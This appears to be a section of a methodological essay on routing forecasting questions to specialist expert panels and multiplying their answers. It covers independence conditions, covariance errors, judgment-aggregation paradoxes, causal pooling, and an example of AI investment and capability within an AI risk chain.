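Smith and colleagues imagine one rational person at the centre who adopts every panel's answers as their own. This makes sense only if three things are true.

Everyone must agree on the structure, meaning the variables, the arrows between them, the policies being compared and how to value the outcomes. If people disagree about whether an arrow belongs in the diagram, Barons and colleagues include it at first, unless most think its effect is weak.

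Everyone must also agree on which panel is expert on which subject. Leonelli and colleagues take this to mean that all panellists are prepared to adopt the designated panel's beliefs on its subject. An economist who thinks the machine-learning panel is wrong about 2040 must set that view aside.

The last requirement is that the panels' uncertainties are independent, meaning that a panel would have no reason to change its answers if it learned the correct values of everything another panel was estimating. The variables themselves can depend on each other. For example, food costs depend heavily on food supply, so the panel on food costs answers separately for each level of supply. Its uncertainty about that relationship must be independent of the supply panel's uncertainty about supply.

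Formally, let θᵢ stand for the unknown quantities that panel i estimates, and let E be all the evidence in the system. The panels are independent if

p(θ₁, θ₂, …, θₘ | E) = p(θ₁ | E) × p(θ₂ | E) × … × p(θₘ | E)

Smith and colleagues proved that four conditions guarantee this. In the table, E₀ is the evidence all the panels share, Eᵢ is the evidence panel i uses for its own quantities, and θ₋ᵢ is the other panels' quantities. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the terms after the bar are already known.

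| Condition | Formally | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Delegable | E ⫫ θ \| E₀, E₁, …, Eₘ | The shared evidence and the panels' own evidence cover everything relevant |
| Separately informed | Eᵢ ⫫ θ₋ᵢ \| E₀, θᵢ | A panel's own evidence is no guide to other panels' quantities |
| Cutting | E₁, …, Eₘ ⫫ θᵢ \| E₀, Eᵢ, θ₋ᵢ | No other panel holds evidence that panel i would want to use |
| Commonly separated | θ₁ ⫫ θ₂ ⫫ … ⫫ θₘ \| E₀ | Given only the shared evidence, the panels' quantities are independent |

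If all four conditions hold, and the panels' answers are enough to calculate a score for every policy, the centre can adopt the answers and each panel can keep updating its own answers independently. Smith and colleagues think that specialists in food production and specialists in how nutrition affects children's schoolwork would probably accept them, since little that one group learns would interest the other.

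The conditions can stop holding when new evidence arrives. Smith and colleagues recommend a rule for which evidence to admit, modelled on the Cochrane reviews, which set standards for medical evidence. Under this rule, the panels leave out any finding that bears on two panels' quantities at once if nobody can separate its effects on each. The system therefore ignores some useful information, though the organiser can still use it to check the results.

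### What happens when the uncertainties are linked

For two uncertain factors x and y, the average of the product is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E means the average over everything that might be true. Earlier sections applied this formula to disagreement between people, but it also applies to a single fact that nobody knows yet.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, both factors are 0.2, and in the other, both are 0.8. Each panel correctly reports 0.5, and the organiser multiplies the reports and gets 0.25. But the product is 0.04 in the first world and 0.64 in the second, so the correct answer is their average, 0.34, which exceeds the organiser's answer by the covariance of the two factors, 0.09.

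The multiplication rule itself hasn't failed. If x is the probability of A and y the probability of B given A, the second panel should have treated A as evidence about which world it is in. A is four times as likely in the high world, so once it has happened, that world has a probability of 0.8. The probability of B given A is therefore

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

and 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. The second panel went wrong by averaging over the two worlds as if A had told it nothing. This is an easy mistake for specialists who see only their own factor.

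The error grows with the length of the chain. If six factors are equally likely to be all 0.2 or all 0.8, multiplying the panels' answers gives 1.6%, while the correct figure is 13%. The error can also be large with just two factors if the bad world is unlikely. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that governments are so incompetent that two late factors in a catastrophe chain are both 0.5, and otherwise both are 0.01. Each panel reports 0.059, and the product is 0.35%. The correct answer is about seven times that, 2.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the bad world.

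Linked factors can also make the product too high. Smith and colleagues give an example in which one panel estimates how often food is contaminated and another estimates how often checks would fail to stop it. In a sample of 100 items, 50 are contaminated and 50 have escaped proper checks, but only five fall in both groups. If each panel sees only its own total, each answers 0.5, and multiplying their answers gives 25% as the share of items that will reach the public contaminated, when the true figure is about 5%. The second panel should have estimated how often contaminated items escape the checks, which is 5 out of 50.

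### Three ways to repair the product

The most direct repair is to define scenarios with the first panel and ask the second panel about each one. In the example with two worlds, the first panel gives each world a probability of 0.5 and says how likely A is in each. The second panel says how likely B is in each, and the organiser adds up the results:

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.34

The NRC's plant damage states served this purpose for reactors. The method works only if the scenario describes whatever links the factors and both panels interpret the scenario the same way. In the growth survey, it was unclear whether interpretations matched.

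A second fix is for panels to pass on distributions instead of single numbers. European institutes built an emergency system called RODOS after the Chernobyl disaster, and its separate models largely passed on only their average forecasts. Smith and colleagues warn that this can be very misleading. For example, if firms will hand their accounts to AI only when its error rate is below 1%, a machine-learning panel might think the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%. An economist who hears only the average, 2%, will forecast no adoption, while one who hears both values will give adoption a 50% chance.

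Even if each panel gives a distribution, the second panel has to say how its answer changes with the first panel's. Suppose two panels each report "0.2 or 0.8, equally likely". The product of their answers would average 0.34 if the factors move together, 0.25 if they are independent and 0.16 if one is high whenever the other is low. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws from each distribution separately will average about 0.25 in all three cases.

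The third repair is to model the shared cause. Barons and colleagues use the example of floods, which can both ruin crops and block the roads that carry food to shops. If the production and distribution panels each forecast floods themselves, their forecasts may contradict each other. Flood risk should therefore be a separate variable that a third panel forecasts, with the production and distribution panels each giving answers for every level of flooding. Carlsmith's idea of turning a hidden cause into a premise is the same repair.

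If nobody can name the cause, an organiser can ask people directly how strongly two quantities move together. In the example with two worlds, each factor has a standard deviation of 0.3, so a correlation of 0.5 would give a covariance of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 and a total of about 0.3. Questions about correlation are hard to answer well, even for people who are good at estimating single quantities. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the research on such questions.

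### When specialists overrule a unanimous group

Dividing a question among experts can also cause problems unrelated to covariance. Suppose a committee of three must judge whether capable AI systems will exist by 2040 and whether firms would deploy them. One member says yes to both, one says yes only to the first, and one says yes only to the second. A majority accepts each premise, but two of the three reject the conclusion that both will happen. The committee can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly, and the two methods give different answers. The philosophers List and Pettit studied this problem in 2002 for groups such as promotion committees, which must base decisions on several connected premises. Routing takes voting on premises further by letting a different subgroup settle each one.

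Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show that subgroups with the power to decide their own questions can overrule a view that everyone holds. In their example, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above it would cause global warming. The committee lets each half decide its own question and also accepts any judgement that all its members share.

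| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on the link to warming | False | True | False |
| Committee | True | True | False |

Although each half of the committee is consistent, the committee as a whole contradicts itself. It accepts that emissions are above the threshold and that emissions that high would cause warming, but denies that there will be warming.

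Dietrich and List prove that this can happen whenever the propositions are sufficiently connected. No procedure can then do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of opinions from each member;
- give at least two people, or two separate subgroups, the final say on at least one proposition each;
- adopt every judgement that all members share;
- always reach a consistent result.

The name comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who proved in 1970 that giving individuals the final say over their private affairs can conflict with what everyone prefers. Herzberg (2014), in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?*, proves that the paradox also holds when people give probabilities. Hill's labour and real estate specialists illustrate this. They agreed on 0.09, but routing gives 0.81.

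Dietrich and List describe several ways out. One is deference, in which a member adopts the other experts' judgements on their own questions. The conflict disappears if even one member does this for all the others, and the food-security system requires everyone to do it. Another is agnosticism, in which a member has no opinion that could conflict with the other experts' answers. The experts' questions can also be unrelated, with no combination of other judgements linking them, but this is impossible in a risk chain because its purpose is to connect its factors. Otherwise the group has to limit the experts' rights or sometimes overrule a unanimous view.

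A routed risk estimate usually avoids the contradiction because the organiser never asks anyone for the total. The specialists may still all think the published number is far too high. Whether that should worry the organiser depends on their reasons. In the table, each half of the committee denies warming because of a belief that the relevant experts reject, so the experts' answers seem the better guide. But if members also have evidence about warming itself, such as temperature records, their agreement is valuable. Dietrich and List similarly argue that, on factual questions, the choice depends on how competent people are on each proposition and how independent their judgements are. An organiser could ask every panel member for a total and publish it beside the product. A large gap would be a reason to look for a missing link between the factors.

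### Agreeing on causes before numbers

*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) proposes a procedure close to routing. In its example, an aid agency wants to know the risk of famine in a region and consults experts on climate, farming and politics. The group first settles which variables directly affect which, such as rainfall affecting crop yields and crop yields affecting political conflict. It then pools the experts' answers separately for each variable given its direct causes, and multiplies the results.

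This order lets the agency give the climatologist the most weight on rainfall and the political scientist the most weight on conflict. It could even rely on a single specialist for each factor, though Bradley and colleagues note that consulting several competent people can have advantages. An ordinary linear pool keeps each person's weight the same across all subjects. Linear pools are the only rules under which the pooled probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event, and is zero whenever everyone says zero. An agency that wants different weights for different subjects therefore has to give up one of these properties, or pool the factors separately as Bradley and colleagues do.

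The procedure also makes the experts' work easier. With four yes-or-no variables, each expert would normally have to give 15 probabilities for combinations such as high rainfall with low yields, low conflict and famine. With Bradley and colleagues' example causal structure, each expert needs to give only nine simpler probabilities.

Their main argument is about independence. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability have nothing to do with each other. One gives each a probability of 0.2, and the other gives each 0.8. Averaging their answers gives 0.5 for drought and 0.5 for instability, but 0.34 for both together. The pooled forecast now implies that drought and instability are linked, which neither expert believes. Bradley and colleagues show that an equal average keeps the agreed independence only if

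(D₁ − D₂) × (I₁ − I₂) = 0

where D and I are the two experts' probabilities for drought and instability. The experts must therefore agree exactly on at least one of the two. Bradley and colleagues also cite a proof by Genest and Wagner that many other pooling rules, including geometric averaging, fail to preserve independence in general.

Genest and Wagner conclude that a pooling rule doesn't need to preserve independence. Bradley and colleagues disagree for cases where the experts agree on independence because they share a view of what causes what. Their procedure pools each factor first, then multiplies, which gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both events happen.

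The better answer depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is generally right and the agency can't tell which, the 0.34 is correct, as in the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. If their disagreements about drought and instability have separate causes, the 0.25 is correct. In a routed estimate, the members of a panel may disagree because of something that also affects other panels, such as how far to trust trend lines, so an organiser should ask for reasons as well as numbers.

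In the first stage, majority voting on causal links can produce a loop even if no expert's own view contains one. Suppose one expert thinks that poor crops cause famine and famine causes conflict, a second thinks that famine causes conflict and conflict causes poor crops, and a third thinks that conflict causes poor crops and poor crops cause famine. Two of the three experts accept each link, so the majority view runs from poor crops to famine to conflict and back to poor crops, which a Bayesian network can't represent. Bradley and colleagues point out that this can't happen if the experts agree on the order of events in time and allow only earlier events to affect later ones.

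### Investment and AI capability

A machine-learning factor and an economic factor in an AI risk chain form such a loop. Investment pays for the chips and research that make AI more capable, which attracts more investment. The solution is to split the loop into periods, as a dynamic Bayesian network does. Economists forecast investment in the first period, machine-learning researchers forecast capability at the end of that period for each level of investment, economists forecast the next period's investment for each level of capability, and so on.

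With two possible levels at each of six steps, the panels would need to make 11 estimates if each answer depended only on the step before, but 63 if it depended on all the earlier steps.

A single period is enough to show how the two panels' answers combine. Suppose economists think high and low investment are equally likely. Machine-learning researchers put the chance of capable systems at 0.6 with high investment and 0.2 with low investment, or 0.4 on average. Economists then put the chance of wide deployment, if the systems exist, at 0.8 after high investment and 0.4 after low investment, because high investment also pays for the data centres that run the systems. The probability of both capable systems and wide deployment is

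(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28

An organiser who multiplied the two averages would get 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The link between the panels raises the total only a sixth above this. Links between the later factors of a catastrophe chain could matter much more, as in the example of incompetent governments.

The wording of the economists' question affects their answer. Asked how likely wide deployment is if capable systems exist, one economist might reason that such systems would probably be the result of high investment, give high investment a probability of 0.75 on that basis, and answer 0.7. Another might imagine someone handing over the systems tomorrow, regardless of past investment, and answer 0.6. Bradley and colleagues call these the evidential and causal readings of a conditional probability. A forecast needs the evidential reading, since multiplying the 0.4 probability of capable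 systems by 0.7 gives the correct probability, 0.28, that they will exist and be widely deployed.

Even with the right diagram, the two panels would struggle to meet the four conditions, because both are uncertain about how much capability each extra dollar buys. If it buys a lot, the researchers' 0.6 is too low, and so is any forecast of how much investors will spend once they see results. The organiser could treat capability per dollar as a shared cause, ask the machine-learning panel to estimate it, and have the economists answer for each possible value.

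The panels would also learn from the same news. Suppose that capability and adoption are each equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, independently of each other, and a survey shows that few firms use AI for important work. This rules out the case where both are 0.8 and leaves the other three equally likely. Each panel lowers its average to 0.4, and the product of their answers is 0.16, but the average of the three remaining products is 0.12. Both panels are right to lower their estimates, but multiplying them gives too high a figure because capability and adoption are no longer independent. If capability is high, adoption must be slow. An organiser could avoid this by giving the survey to the economists alone and asking them about adoption at each level of capability, but would lose the survey's evidence about capability.

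Some panels will have evidence that another panel needs. Researchers at AI companies may know their employers' spending plans, which the economists would want to see. Smith and colleagues suggest that a panel should pass on such evidence immediately. That works for a council's advisers, who share a goal, but AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their plans secret.

An organiser can at least check for links that everyone missed. Smith and colleagues suggest comparing a system's forecasts with what happens, in case the individual models do well but the structure that connects them is wrong. For AI, the organiser could ask both panels for yearly forecasts and check whether the two sets are often too low in the same years. If so, the panels' uncertainties are probably linked, and simply multiplying their answers will make the total too low. This check is possible for capability and investment,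 which both produce new data every year, but not for the probability of catastrophe.
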